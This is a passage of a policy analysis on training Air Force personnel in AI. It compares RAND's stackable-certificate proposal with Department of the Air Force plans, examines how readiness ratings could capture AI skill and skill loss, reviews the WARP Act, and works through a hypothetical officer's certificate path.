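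The 30-day rule makes training harder to plan. An instructor who teaches the typical mistakes of one model may have to rewrite the lesson several times a year. That favors short courses taken close to the job, as RAND proposes, and lessons on how to check any model's output.

Hegseth also wants funding decisions to depend mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help missions. Usage is far easier to count than mission benefit, but it doesn't measure skill, because a unit that accepted every AI recommendation unchecked would still score well.

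Hegseth came closest to mandating training when he introduced GenAI.mil, the Department of War's platform for commercial AI models. He told all personnel to learn the platform and start using it in their work immediately, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department offers all employees free training on the platform, but its announcements describe the training as optional.

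The Department of War (2026) reported that more than 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months. That is a large number for a department with about three million military and civilian personnel, even if it includes contractors. But it counts anyone who has used the platform, and doesn't show how many took a course first.

### The April strategy and talent plan

Before RAND's report came out, the Department of the Air Force (2026) made many of the same points in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which it cleared for release on April 17. The department called the idea that AI belongs with information technology staff a "common misperception" and warned that confining expertise there would cut AI projects off from people who know the work.

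The strategy also ties AI to readiness. In the foreword, Secretary Meink called AI "foundational to our readiness." The "AI for Readiness & Sustainment" mission area is about keeping aircraft available, making maintenance more efficient and improving supply chains. The department thus presented AI mainly as a tool that makes units readier. RAND's report added the claim that people's skill with the tool is itself part of readiness.

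The strategy promises standardized training courses and "certification pathways" in several tiers. The lowest would teach everyone basic concepts, and the highest would include managing AI agents and running AI on equipment in the field. Supervisors are to write AI skills into job descriptions and performance evaluations. Leaders "must allow" their people to attend training, although the strategy doesn't specify how many hours.

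It gives no deadline, target or funding amount for any of this. Those details may come in an implementation plan, but the department had not set a release date for it, according to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026).

The department also approved an AI Hiring and Talent Development Plan in April, in response to Hegseth's order. The plan covers recruiting, retention and training, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*. To recruit AI professionals, the department would speed up hiring, look for competitive pay incentives and match candidates with important projects. To retain them, it proposes a "dual-track" career model in which experts can advance without moving into management. The model would include members of the Guard and Reserve who have AI experience from civilian jobs.

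The training part of the strategy sets the same baseline for all personnel. People who hold or want an "AI-aligned role" would also have to prove their skill instead of just completing a course. This addresses the objection that certificates may record little more than attendance. But the proof requirement would not apply to most of the people RAND has in mind. An intelligence officer who rules out false alarms in satellite images needs more than the baseline, yet may not count as holding an AI role. The strategy's middle tiers could serve such officers if the department decides which fields should take that training.

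The announcement of the talent plan gives no figures or deadlines either. Susan Davenport, the department's chief data and AI officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department planned to consider special hiring and pay powers like those it uses for acquisition staff. The value of the incentives had still not been announced in May.

### The promise to train every airman

Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force David Wolfe, the service's senior enlisted leader, said at a Military Officers Association of America event on May 8 that the Air Force was about to introduce training to "get everybody to a baseline of AI literacy." Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks in *CMSAF: Air Force to Train Every Airman on AI* and said the start date was not yet clear.

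Wolfe began assembling an "AI Action Team" in December 2025, within a week of taking up his post, after a question from the audience at a service forum. The team grew from about 30 officers and enlisted members to about 100, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). It advises leaders on ethical problems and looks for new uses of AI.

A baseline course for everyone would have to be short. A four-hour course for the 321,500 active-duty airmen in the 2026 budget would take nearly 1.3 million training hours, about half as many as a 40-hour certificate for every officer. A team of 100 could hardly teach so many people in person, so most would probably learn online.

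The Navy had started on a smaller scale. About 500 sailors had taken its AI orientation class by May, and its senior enlisted leader, John Perryman, said that almost anybody could use language models with a little training. He is probably right, but catching the models' errors also takes knowledge of the job and some skepticism. Whether four hours would instill that skepticism depends on how much of the time is spent finding errors rather than writing prompts.

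### Courses people can already take

Air Education and Training Command, which runs most Air Force schooling, began with its own staff. *Air Force Equips Staff for Digital Future* (Murray, 2025) reports that more than half of those who answered a November 2023 survey rated their data literacy as basic or lower. Such ratings are a rough guide, since people who know little about data may not recognize the gaps in their knowledge.

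Air Education and Training Command responded with a foundational course in data literacy, which it made mandatory for all its staff. It also added apparently optional "learning pathways" on subjects such as AI, and planned to require director-level staff to take AI training. Neither account gives the length of the course or the number of people who have finished it. The course could help the people who run Air Force schools teach better, but it doesn't reach their students directly.

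The command went further on August 17, 2026, when it signed new guidance for the whole training system. Air Education and Training Command's *2026 AETC Information Technology, Data, and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Guidance* (2026) puts AI fluency "on par with marksmanship" and has the firm targets that the April documents lack:

- All core training doctrine should include standards for data and AI literacy.
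- All graduates of basic military training and technical training should demonstrate baseline data literacy.
- Ten percent of a "targeted workforce" should earn a new Data Skills Certification within 24 months.
- The command should identify and track everyone with advanced AI skills, using special codes in personnel records.

The targets are less demanding than they appear because graduates have to demonstrate data literacy, not AI literacy. The guidance also doesn't define the targeted workforce, so ten percent could mean 200 of 2,000 analysts or 5,000 of 50,000 staff and students. Literacy is supposed to continue through professional military education, but the numerical targets for graduates stop at technical training, so they don't cover the mid-career officers RAND would start with.

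The command plans to pay for its modernization by retiring old computer systems. It also hopes to use AI to cut the average length of training in technical specialties by 20 percent. A 50-day course shortened by that much would take 40 days. The ten days saved would be ample for AI lessons, but units short of mechanics would presumably prefer to have the graduates sooner.

Demand for training seems strong, at least on some bases. Highland reports in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* that all the seats were full at a July 23 AI workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, and latecomers stood along the walls. The sessions covered writing prompts, AI agents and how models behave. More than 350 people attended, and a Google specialist was among the teachers, according to a photo caption by Shirk (2026). An AI vendor knows its products well, but it has less reason than the Air Force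 to emphasize when not to use them.

Longer courses have reached much smaller groups. In an earlier year, more than 40 digital experts from across the department spent four days in Dayton, Ohio, learning to buy, design and deploy AI systems, according to Alia-Novobilski's *AI Literacy Course trains digital experts for the future*. In February 2025, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center listed a course on AI and other new technologies that the Test Pilot School ran with Stanford University. That course is closest to what RAND wants because it taught members of one profession about the AI they would meet in their work.

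Warrant officers, whom RAND considers especially suited to certificates, attend an eight-week school when they enter the rank. The U.S. Air Force says the school emphasizes communication, leadership, innovation and integration. This focus is reasonable because candidates arrive with technical knowledge, but it means most of their AI training would have to come before or after the school.

These examples suggest that general introductions to AI are easier to find than lessons on the errors likely in a particular field. The list is incomplete, though, and the Air Force may well run better field-specific courses.

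### Changes to officer education

RAND wants certificates included in professional military education, and the Air Force has been changing how officers attend it. The service has new rules on who goes to Air Command and Staff College in person and has widened the attendance window. Air Force Times also reported changes to intermediate and senior resident schooling as part of a broader policy review. Certificates offered only in resident courses would miss officers who study in other ways.

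Air University, which runs the Air Force's officer schools, has also expanded a format it calls Agile. In fiscal year 2026, it used this format to teach 315 officers from more than 40 career fields at five locations in the Pacific region, Europe and the continental United States (Blankenship, 2026, *Air University expands Agile PME opportunities across the Total Force*). The officers stayed connected to their units while they studied.

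This is a precedent for RAND's idea of learning without leaving the unit for a year, but it is still small, with one place for roughly every 200 active-duty Air Force officers. The mix of career fields would also help with some AI lessons more than others. Officers from 40 fields could usefully debate when a commander should let an AI agent act alone, but few would need to practice on satellite images.

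### Thin guidance from the Pentagon

The Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance and services, including training, to the Air Force and the other military services. It also leads "Responsible AI," the department's effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, while the services put the policies into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on October 14, 2026.

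Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions for Responsible AI by February. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the audit, the office was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. GAO recommended that the department deal with the staffing problem, and the department agreed.

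The vacancies affect what instructors can teach, though they don't directly stop anyone from teaching a course. The Responsible AI staff work on how to test and monitor AI systems and when to trust them. Without clear central guidance, each service has to find its own answers. An airman and a sailor on the same joint staff could then learn different rules for checking the same tool on GenAI.mil.

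There are signs of this problem already. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, Air Force officials building their own oversight system during that time had trouble getting practices from other parts of the department. The Air Force also told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. That limits what a course can achieve, because a maintenance officer may learn to ask which jets an engine forecasting model was trained on and find that the supplier won't say.

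In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility and set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. GAO still listed its workforce recommendations as open in May 2026. Until the department defines that workforce, it will find it hard to apply consistently the talent plan's rule that people in AI-aligned roles must prove their skill.

### How the plans compare with RAND's proposal

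| Point | RAND's proposal | The department's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes first | Officers and warrant officers in fields that need the skills | Everyone for the baseline, with more for AI roles |
| Subjects | AI, data literacy, cyber-enabled operations | AI and data literacy, up to managing AI agents |
| Timing | Shortly before a job requires the skill | From basic training onward |
| Format | Stackable certificates | Tiered courses, "certification pathways" and a Data Skills Certification |
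| Proof of skill | Certificates as a measurable pathway | Validation for AI roles |
| Careers | Consider certificates in promotion and assignment | AI skills in evaluations, and a separate track for experts |
| Evidence | Pilot programs and assessment before wide adoption | Mostly targets for coverage, with some for results |

RAND's proposal adds least on format, since its tiered "certification pathways" are close to the stackable certificates the department had already promised. It adds more on timing and audience. Baseline training for everyone leaves a large gap between the airman who needs an hour's introduction and the engineer who builds the software. RAND's proposed courses for particular fields, taken just before a relevant assignment, would fill that gap.

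RAND would test certificates before introducing them widely, while Air Education and Training Command has set a target for how many people should earn its certification but has not required a trial first. The command also wants users to make fewer data errors, which a trial could measure. If errors fell across the command, however, better software might be the reason. To check whether certification helped, the command could certify staff at some schools first and compare their error rates with those of similar schools using the same software.

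### Has the department replied to RAND?

The August guidance is probably not a response to RAND's report. It doesn't mention RAND, and the command signed it six days after RAND published the report, which is likely too little time to draft seven lines of effort with targets and responsible offices for each.

It is unclear whether the department has formally responded to RAND, started a pilot program or set aside money for certificates. The strategy, the talent plan and the August guidance don't mention any of these steps, but that is weak evidence that none has been taken, because the first two documents predate RAND's report and all three are only a small part of the public record. The command's guidance called for an implementation plan within 90 days, or by mid-November, with detailed tasks, timelines and resources. If the command intends to test its certification before expanding it,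 that plan is the natural place to explain how.

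## Could readiness ratings register AI skill, and the skills AI may erode?

An Air Force readiness report has two main parts. In the first, a commander counts people, training and equipment. In the second, the commander judges whether the unit can do its job. Under current rules, a unit that trusts AI too much could fail at its job and still get the top rating in the first part.

### How the Air Force rates a unit

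The Department of the Air Force's *Readiness* (2026), a June policy directive, calls the first part an "objective" assessment of resources and the second a "subjective" assessment of capability. The department uses both when weighing budget decisions.

The resource rating starts with percentages in four areas, which the U.S. Air Force's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2024) sets out:

| Area | What the unit calculates | Needed for level 1 | Level 4 |
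|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | People available, as a share of funded posts | 90% of all posts and 85% of critical ones | Below 70%, or below 65% of critical posts |
| Training | People trained, as a share of people assigned | 85% | Below 55% |
| Equipment on hand | Items held, as a share of items authorized | 90% | Below 65% (60% for aircraft) |
| Equipment condition | Items ready for use, as a share of items held | 90% (75% for aircraft) | Below 60% (50% for aircraft) |

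A unit's overall level is the lowest of the four levels. C-1 means the unit has the resources and training for all its wartime missions, and C-4 means it needs more resources or training before it can undertake them. A squadron with every post filled and every jet working is still C-4 if only half its people are trained. A commander who thinks the overall level is misleading can change it only with a general's approval, which lasts one month.

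Functional area managers, who are officials at Air Force headquarters, decide much of what goes into these percentages. They choose the critical specialties and the equipment to count, and they define "mission ready" for airmen in each kind of unit. AI skill therefore affects the training level only if one of these managers makes it a requirement. A manager can also put a course in a "secondary" category, so that data is collected on who has taken it without affecting the rating.

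For the capability rating, the commander answers "Yes," "Qualified Yes" or "No" for each mission-essential task on a list. Each task has standards and the conditions under which the unit must meet them. If the unit misses a single standard, the reporting software marks the task "No," and one "No" should normally make the whole mission a "No." The commander can override either result but has to explain why.

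Each standard has two values. The observed value is what evaluators saw the unit do in an exercise or inspection. The assessed value is the commander's own figure, which can rest on judgment, and only this value affects the rating. This makes sense because an exercise may be a year old, and half the people who took part may have left the unit. Commanders are supposed to consider recent performance, but a bad exercise result doesn't lower the rating by itself.

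The Space Force uses the same four areas and the same three answers. Its instruction, *Readiness Reporting* (2026), came out six days after RAND's report and is somewhat stricter about evidence. A "Yes" answer "should reflect demonstrated performance in training or operations."

### A squadron that is ready on paper

An imaginary intelligence squadron looks for missile launchers in satellite images. All 100 of its posts are filled, and 95 people are available. It has 60 analysts in its critical specialty, of whom 57 are available. Headquarters requires a certificate in the squadron's image-recognition software for "mission ready" status, and 57 analysts hold one. The squadron has 48 of its 50 authorized workstations, and 46 of those work. It therefore scores 95 percent for both personnel and training, and 96 percent for both equipment on hand and equipment condition, so it is rated C-1.

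One of its tasks is to find at least 8 of every 10 launchers within two hours. Inspectors test it twice. In the first test, the enemy has changed its camouflage, and the software marks fuel trucks instead of launchers. The analysts trust the software and find only 5 of 10 launchers. In the second test, the connection to the software fails. The analysts search by eye and find 8 launchers, but it takes them six hours.

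| Rating | Software gives wrong output | Software is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | No change | No change |
| Training | No change, because 57 analysts still hold the certificate | No change |
| Equipment on hand | No change | No change |
| Equipment condition | No change, because the workstations run normally | Falls only if the software or its server counts as the squadron's equipment |
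| Overall resource level | C-1 | C-1, or as low as C-4 |
| Task | "No," if the commander lowers the assessed value | "No," if the commander lowers the assessed value and the task's conditions include working without the software |

The outage could drop the squadron to C-4 or leave it at C-1, depending on how the server that runs the software is listed and who owns it. If headquarters lists the server as an essential item in a group of its own, and the squadron's only server is down, 0 percent of that group is ready. Equipment condition then falls to level 4, and the whole squadron becomes C-4. If another organization owns the server, the squadron stays at C-1, because units count only their own resources. This would presumably be the case for the commercial models on GenAI.mil. Even a listed server might not lower the rating, because the reporting software treats equipment as available when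 no data system tracks its condition, and an outage that the squadron can fix within its required response time doesn't count.

The task rating is a better place to record either failure. The inspectors record 5 out of 10 as the observed value, but that alone doesn't change the rating. If the commander then enters 5 as the assessed value, the task becomes "No," and normally the mission does too. The U.S. Air Force requires a written explanation when a fully resourced unit reports that it can't do its core mission. Headquarters could learn more about AI from that explanation than from any count of certificates, because it would describe a squadron that had the people, the courses and the machines and still failed. But a commander who thought the camouflage test unfair could leave the assessed value at 8 and report "Yes."

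The current readiness rating system can register AI failures without a new category for AI, provided commanders are candid and headquarters writes suitable tasks. Headquarters could add a condition to existing tasks, such as "with image-recognition software unavailable," and set a realistic standard for performing them that way. This would fit the Air Force's rule that task standards should focus on what a unit can do rather than what it has.

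Adding a certificate to the definition of "mission ready" is easier, but it can change the rating when nothing else has changed. If only 40 of the 60 analysts held the certificate on the day headquarters required it, the training level would drop to 3 and the squadron would become C-3, even though no analyst had gotten worse at finding launchers. The squadron would return to C-1 once 11 more analysts passed, perhaps without anyone having gotten better.

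### How likely are these failures?

Studies outside the armed forces suggest that both are real risks, though none comes close to measuring the risk for a squadron.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the nearest evidence on trusting wrong output, a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most.

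This result suggests that a short course, such as a four-hour introduction, could move airmen from mild suspicion to overconfidence. The experiment didn't test this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Still, the task resembles what some operators do, and the result is a good reason for any AI course to focus on wrong outputs.

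The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

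The work is much like searching satellite images, in that an expert looks for something small and rare while software marks suspicious spots. The speed of the decline is also worrying, if AI caused it. But the study compared two periods and wasn't a randomized trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the difference. It also covered only 19 doctors and didn't show how quickly they would recover with practice.

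Pilots are a closer match for the Air Force, although the evidence on them is older and concerns ordinary cockpit automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. If AI has the same effect, a planner who stops weighing alternatives might lose more skill than a mechanic who stops filling in forms by hand. This is only a reasonable guess, because the study had just 16 pilots and no record of how good they were before they got used to automation.

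People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, about half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. Unlike the colonoscopy study, the experiment was randomized, but it covered only about an hour of learning. It is most relevant to technical schools, where Air Education and Training Command hopes to use AI to shorten courses by a fifth, because students could finish sooner but know less.

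None of this shows that units do worse overall with AI. A squadron whose analysts lose some skill may still find far more launchers than before, as long as the software works. But unlike anyone in a Polish hospital, an enemy has good reason to disable or deceive the software.

### Certificates, tests with AI and tests without it

Counting certificates would be the simplest way to put AI skill into the ratings, because it fits the existing training formula and personnel records could supply the numbers. It is also the easiest method to game. A unit can send people to the shortest approved course the week before a report is due, and whoever runs the course can make the test easy. Since 85 percent is enough for the top level, a commander can leave out the busiest analysts, who may be the most likely to handle difficult cases.

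The formula is especially lenient for small teams. In groups of nine or fewer, the Air Force replaces the true percentage with a figure from a table. Two qualified people out of three count as 80 percent instead of 67, which is training level 2 instead of level 3. If a unit depended on three AI specialists and one lost the qualification, the rating would fall only slightly.

Tests that let analysts use AI are closer to how units will work, but their scores measure the analyst and the software together. New software could raise a squadron's score even as its analysts got worse. Testers could also inflate scores by choosing images like the ones the software was trained on.

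It would help if testers slipped known mistakes into the software's output during the squadron's ordinary work and counted how many the analysts caught. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice. The testers would also have to count the good outputs that analysts rejected. Analysts who knew a test was under way would probably be more alert than on a normal night shift.

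Testing the same tasks without AI shows what people can still do alone. A second squadron might have the same certificates as the first, and both might find 9 out of 10 launchers with working software. Without it, the first might find 8 and the second 4. Only a test with the software off would reveal this difference, which would matter a great deal if the network went down on the first day of a war.

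A commander who knew the test was coming could have people practice by hand for a week and then go back to the software. The test could also mislead by making a sensible use of AI look like a failure. If software lets analysts search fifty times as many images, they will miss launchers for every hour they spend practicing by eye. It makes little sense to demand the same speed without the software. The standard might allow six hours instead of two, or cover only the most important areas.

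Testing analysts with the software turned off also can't measure overtrust, because the analysts who accepted fuel trucks as launchers might be excellent at finding launchers by eye. The Air Force would therefore need both tests on the same tasks, one with planted errors and one with no AI.

Every measured Air Force unit already reports separately on its training and equipment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, and that report does not affect its C-level, the main readiness rating. A similar report on working without AI would let headquarters see the problem before attaching consequences to it. The comparison is limited, though, because the existing report counts trained people and serviceable equipment, so a unit can do well without showing that it could work under attack.

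### Records of skill, and the argument over adaptability

Even a good test is of limited use if nobody records the results. In one of its April 2025 reports, RAND found that the Air Force lacked a comprehensive way to track the proficiency of "mission-ready airmen," meaning people able to work in small teams, outside their usual specialties, at remote airfields. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this made it hard to know who was proficient, just as the service was moving to a deployment cycle that requires units to reach set levels of proficiency by set dates.

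RAND recommended a qualification program, proficiency targets for training events, and a marker in personnel records, such as a prefix on the specialty code. Air Education and Training Command has a similar plan to tag people with advanced AI skills. Such a marker should expire. If the Polish doctors' skills did slip within three months, a code earned in 2026 would be weak evidence of an airman's skill in 2028.

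RAND also found confusion in wings about who counted as mission-ready. The readiness instruction may add to that confusion, because it uses nearly the same phrase for any airman trained to do their part of a unit's mission and leaves the details to each functional area manager. If managers add AI skill to that definition separately, "trained" could mean an afternoon of online training in one field and a supervised test in another, and both fields could report the same percentage of trained airmen.

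Personnel records may not capture some of the qualities that matter most. Oliverio described judgment, initiative and the ability to adapt under pressure as among the qualities that are hard to quantify. People need all three to notice that an AI system has started to make mistakes and find another way to do the job. Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer and former RAND researcher, told Oliverio that the military no longer has much trouble collecting information about its experience, but that turning it into knowledge is harder. An AI test would have the same problem unless somebody used the scores to change a course or a tool.

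The defense scholar Nora Bensahel said leaders won't get used to trying things that might not work unless the institution has "some tolerance for failure." The Air Force's inspection policy works against such tolerance. In February 2026 Lieutenant General Scott Pleus announced no-notice inspections of units' combat readiness, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Plans No-Notice Readiness Review* (2026). "If they fail an inspection, that is a commander's fault," he said.

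These inspections would be a good setting for testing people with the AI turned off, because nobody could practice beforehand. But they would also give commanders a strong reason to keep AI-off tasks out of the inspection, or to discourage people from using AI at all. The Air Force forbids using readiness assessments to grade unit performance, and the Space Force doesn't let them count in a commander's appraisal. The same protection would make sense for the first few years of AI tests, at least until the service knows what a normal score is.

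Outsiders can't easily check whether exercises test the right things. *Rated Ready is Not Ready* (Hoffman, 2026) makes this complaint about US exercises with South Korea. The two governments announced that their planned joint command had met every criterion, but they didn't publish the tasks or the criteria. Hoffman was a private in South Korea in November 2010, when North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong. His squad drew live ammunition, got into its vehicle and waited, because no exercise had taught them what to do next. As he concedes, one private's experience that afternoon can't show that the exercises failed. But his remedy would work for AI. The military could publish which units practice which tasks and who grades them, while keeping the grades secret. Congress could learn a good deal from a list of the tasks that units practice without AI, and the list would not have to reveal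 which squadrons do them badly.

### The WARP Act

Senators Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, want the Department of War to study the problem first. They introduced the U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act, on June 4. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* presents it with a second bill, on human responsibility for the use of force.

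RAND is concerned that airmen know too little about AI, while the WARP Act mainly addresses the skills they may lose because of it. The act would require the Secretary of War to assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills" and to name a senior official to run the work. The assessment would have to identify the jobs in which skills are most likely to fade and hardest to recover. It would also cover misplaced confidence in AI output, and so address both of the imaginary squadron's failures.

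The bill's research design is better than anything the Air Force appears to have now. Researchers would have to measure people's performance before they start using AI, while they use it, and after it is taken away, then time how long they take to recover their original level. The bill is less firm about methods. One passage says the research "may include" controlled experiments or realistic simulations, while another requires the first report to Congress to contain preliminary findings from controlled experiments.

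The deadlines are:

- The assessment must begin by August 1, 2027.
- A first report is due within one year of the bill becoming law.
- A report on studies that follow people over time is due within three years of the bill becoming law.
- A briefing to Congress must follow each report within 90 days.

The first two deadlines leave little time between them. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the department could wait until August 2027 to begin and would then have five months to produce experimental findings. The three-year report would arrive at the end of 2029, when the AI systems in the study would be long out of date. Findings about people, such as how much practice it takes to keep a skill, might stay useful longer.

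The bill would not change any readiness rating. It calls for recommendations on "readiness metrics," among other things, and the department would decide what to do with them. It provides no money, although the first report would have to identify what further resources the research needs.

The bill looks unlikely to pass this year. The Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and BillTrack50's *WARP Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since. If Congress doesn't pass it, alone or as part of a larger defense bill, before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

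The research depends on measuring people before they use AI, so delay makes it harder. So many people already use GenAI.mil that it is probably too late to find out how well they did many kinds of office work without it. Fighter pilots have yet to receive their uncrewed aircraft, so the Air Force can still test them beforehand, and it doesn't need a law to start now.

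## How would stackable certificates work?

RAND wants AI training to be "stackable, scaffolded continuous," as Air Force Times quoted it. "Stackable" refers to how the certificates fit together, and "scaffolded" to how much help students get as they learn.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Credential Resources* calls a credential stackable if it belongs to a sequence that people can accumulate over time to build their qualifications and move along a career path to different and perhaps better-paid jobs. *What is a Credential* (2024), a fact sheet from ACTE, an association for career and technical education, adds that the credentials should not duplicate one another.

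About two weeks after RAND's report, the U.S. Department of Labor expanded on this definition in *Promoting High-Quality Industry-Recognized Credentials* (2026). It told states that each credential should have value on its own, and that holding one should make the next easier to earn or more useful. An officer's pay depends on rank and years of service, so a certificate can't lead directly to a better-paid job. But the Air Force could still ask whether a unit would be better off if an officer earned only the first certificate.

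### Certificates and other credentials

| Credential | What it shows | Who issues it | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The holder finished a defined course | A school, professional body or employer | Not necessarily |
| Certification | The holder passed a demanding test, often after some work experience | An industry association or a company | Yes |
| License | The holder may legally do a particular job | A government agency | Yes |
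| Degree | The holder completed a full academic program | A college or university | No |
| Digital badge | The holder met whatever criteria the issuer set | Any organization that issues badges | Only if the issuer sets a date |

A digital badge is a way to record an achievement, so the same badge format can represent an afternoon's course or a difficult exam.

RAND uses the term "certificate," but the Air Force needs a stronger credential because people can earn a certificate without taking a test. The Air Force could add a test and an expiry date to its own certificates. Strictly, it couldn't call them certifications, because the Department of the Air Force's *Voluntary Credentialing Programs* (2024) reserves that word for credentials from non-governmental bodies.

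Credentials in the same document include specialty codes and "special experience identifiers," which are extra codes in a personnel record. A set of AI certificates could therefore add up to one of these identifiers, and the Air Force wouldn't have to invent a new kind of qualification.

### How certificates combine

Certificates can stack upward, with each covering the same subject at a higher level than the last. Some Air Force badges appear to work this way already. Air Education and Training Command lists network management badges for associates, technicians, professionals and engineers, as well as bronze and silver badges in project management.

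Certificates can also stack across subjects. An officer with a certificate in checking what software finds in satellite images might add one in judging data quality. Neither course requires the other, but an officer with both could notice that the software is making mistakes and work out that old images are the cause.

Finally, certificates can count toward a degree at some colleges, but the U.S. Department of Labor warns that acceptance depends on the subject, how recently the student earned the credit and whether it meets a requirement of the degree. Nearly all officers already have a bachelor's degree, so they would mostly be working toward a master's, and few universities are likely to give graduate credit for a three-day course on one piece of software. Degree credit is more useful to enlisted members, who can apply some credentials toward an associate degree from the Community College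 of the Air Force.

Sideways stacking probably suits most officers best, because the AI part of their work is small and differs from job to job. Higher levels make sense for the few who choose AI tools or set them up for others.

### Scaffolding and just-in-time delivery

Scaffolding means giving students a lot of help at first and taking it away as they improve. In a course on image software, the instructor might begin by pointing out which of the vehicles marked by the software look doubtful and why. Students would then get a batch of images with a hint that five of the marks are wrong, followed by a batch with no hint. In the last exercise, the software would fail halfway through.

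This is harder to do across separate courses than within one. If two years pass between certificates, some students will have forgotten the earlier material, and the next instructor will have to spend time reviewing it and bring back some of the help.

A single long course also lets students concentrate without being called back to their desks and get to know people in the same line of work. But the Air Force has to choose the content before it knows which jobs the students will hold, so some will learn to supervise AI agents years before they work with one.

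Just-in-time training shortens the wait between learning a tool and using it, so students have less time to forget and are more likely to learn the version they will use. It works only if the Air Force knows an officer's next job early enough and has a place on the course in the few weeks before the job starts. Replacements sent to a unit at the start of a war might not have time for the course, so anything an officer would need on the first day of a conflict is better taught early and refreshed.

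### One officer's path over six years

The officer, courses and numbers in this example are invented. Year 1 begins when the officer finishes initial skills training, just before joining a squadron that searches satellite images.

| Year | Certificate | Content | Hours | Test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking image software | False alarms, the software's typical mistakes, searching by eye | 24 | Review 100 marked images that contain planted errors | 4 hours every year |
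| 2 | Data for intelligence | Where data comes from, what is missing, how to combine sources | 32 | Trace a wrong assessment back to the bad data | None |
| 4 | Supervising AI agents | Setting limits, checking plans, taking over | 40 | Run a simulated operation in which an agent goes wrong | 8 hours every two years |
| 6 | Leading a team that uses AI | Choosing which tasks need checks, testing people without the software | 24 | Design and run a test for a team of analysts | None |

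The officer takes each certificate in the weeks before a new job. The jobs are combining satellite images with intercepted signals in year 2, planning operations with the help of AI agents in year 4, and leading a team of analysts in year 6. The data course adds a skill at the same level as the image course. The last two courses are more advanced and build on the image course, as the officer goes from catching one program's errors to deciding how a whole team should catch them.

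The four courses take 120 hours. Renewals add 28 hours, with five 4-hour refreshers on image software and one 8-hour refresher on agents. The total is 148 hours, or about 25 a year on average, but the hours are spread unevenly, with 44 in year 4 and only 4 in each of years 3 and 5.

This is little training by civilian standards. Workforce Pell Grants, new federal grants for short job-training programs, require at least 150 hours of instruction over at least eight weeks. The officer's entire six-year path would fall just short of that minimum.

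If the Air Force instead taught the same 120 hours in a three-week course at the start of year 1, with refreshers on the same schedule, the training would take 156 hours over six years. Stacking saves only 8 of those hours for an officer who completes the whole path. The saving comes from not having to keep up the material on agents for three years before using it.

Certificates save much more time for an officer who leaves the field early. Someone who left intelligence work at the end of year 3 would have spent 64 hours on certificates, compared with 136 on the long course and its refreshers. The case for certificates is strongest in fields where careers are hard to predict.

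### When the Air Force replaces a tool

At the start of year 3, the Air Force replaces the image software the officer learned in year 1. Of the 24 hours in that first certificate, 16 covered ideas that apply to any image software, such as how to deal with false alarms. The other 8 covered one product's controls and typical mistakes.

If the course has separate modules, the officer takes a new 8-hour module and repeats the test instead of taking that year's 4-hour refresher, which raises the six-year total from 148 hours to 152. If the course is a single block, the officer has to repeat all 24 hours, and the total rises to 168. For 1,000 analysts, the difference between the two designs would be 16,000 working hours.

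The Air Force would also have to decide what happens to the certificates that build on the first when it replaces software. Suspending only the certificate tied to the old tool, and leaving the data and agent certificates in force, would make more sense than letting all or none of them lapse. Losing them all could disqualify a whole career field at once, while keeping them all could leave an officer certified to check software that the unit no longer owned.

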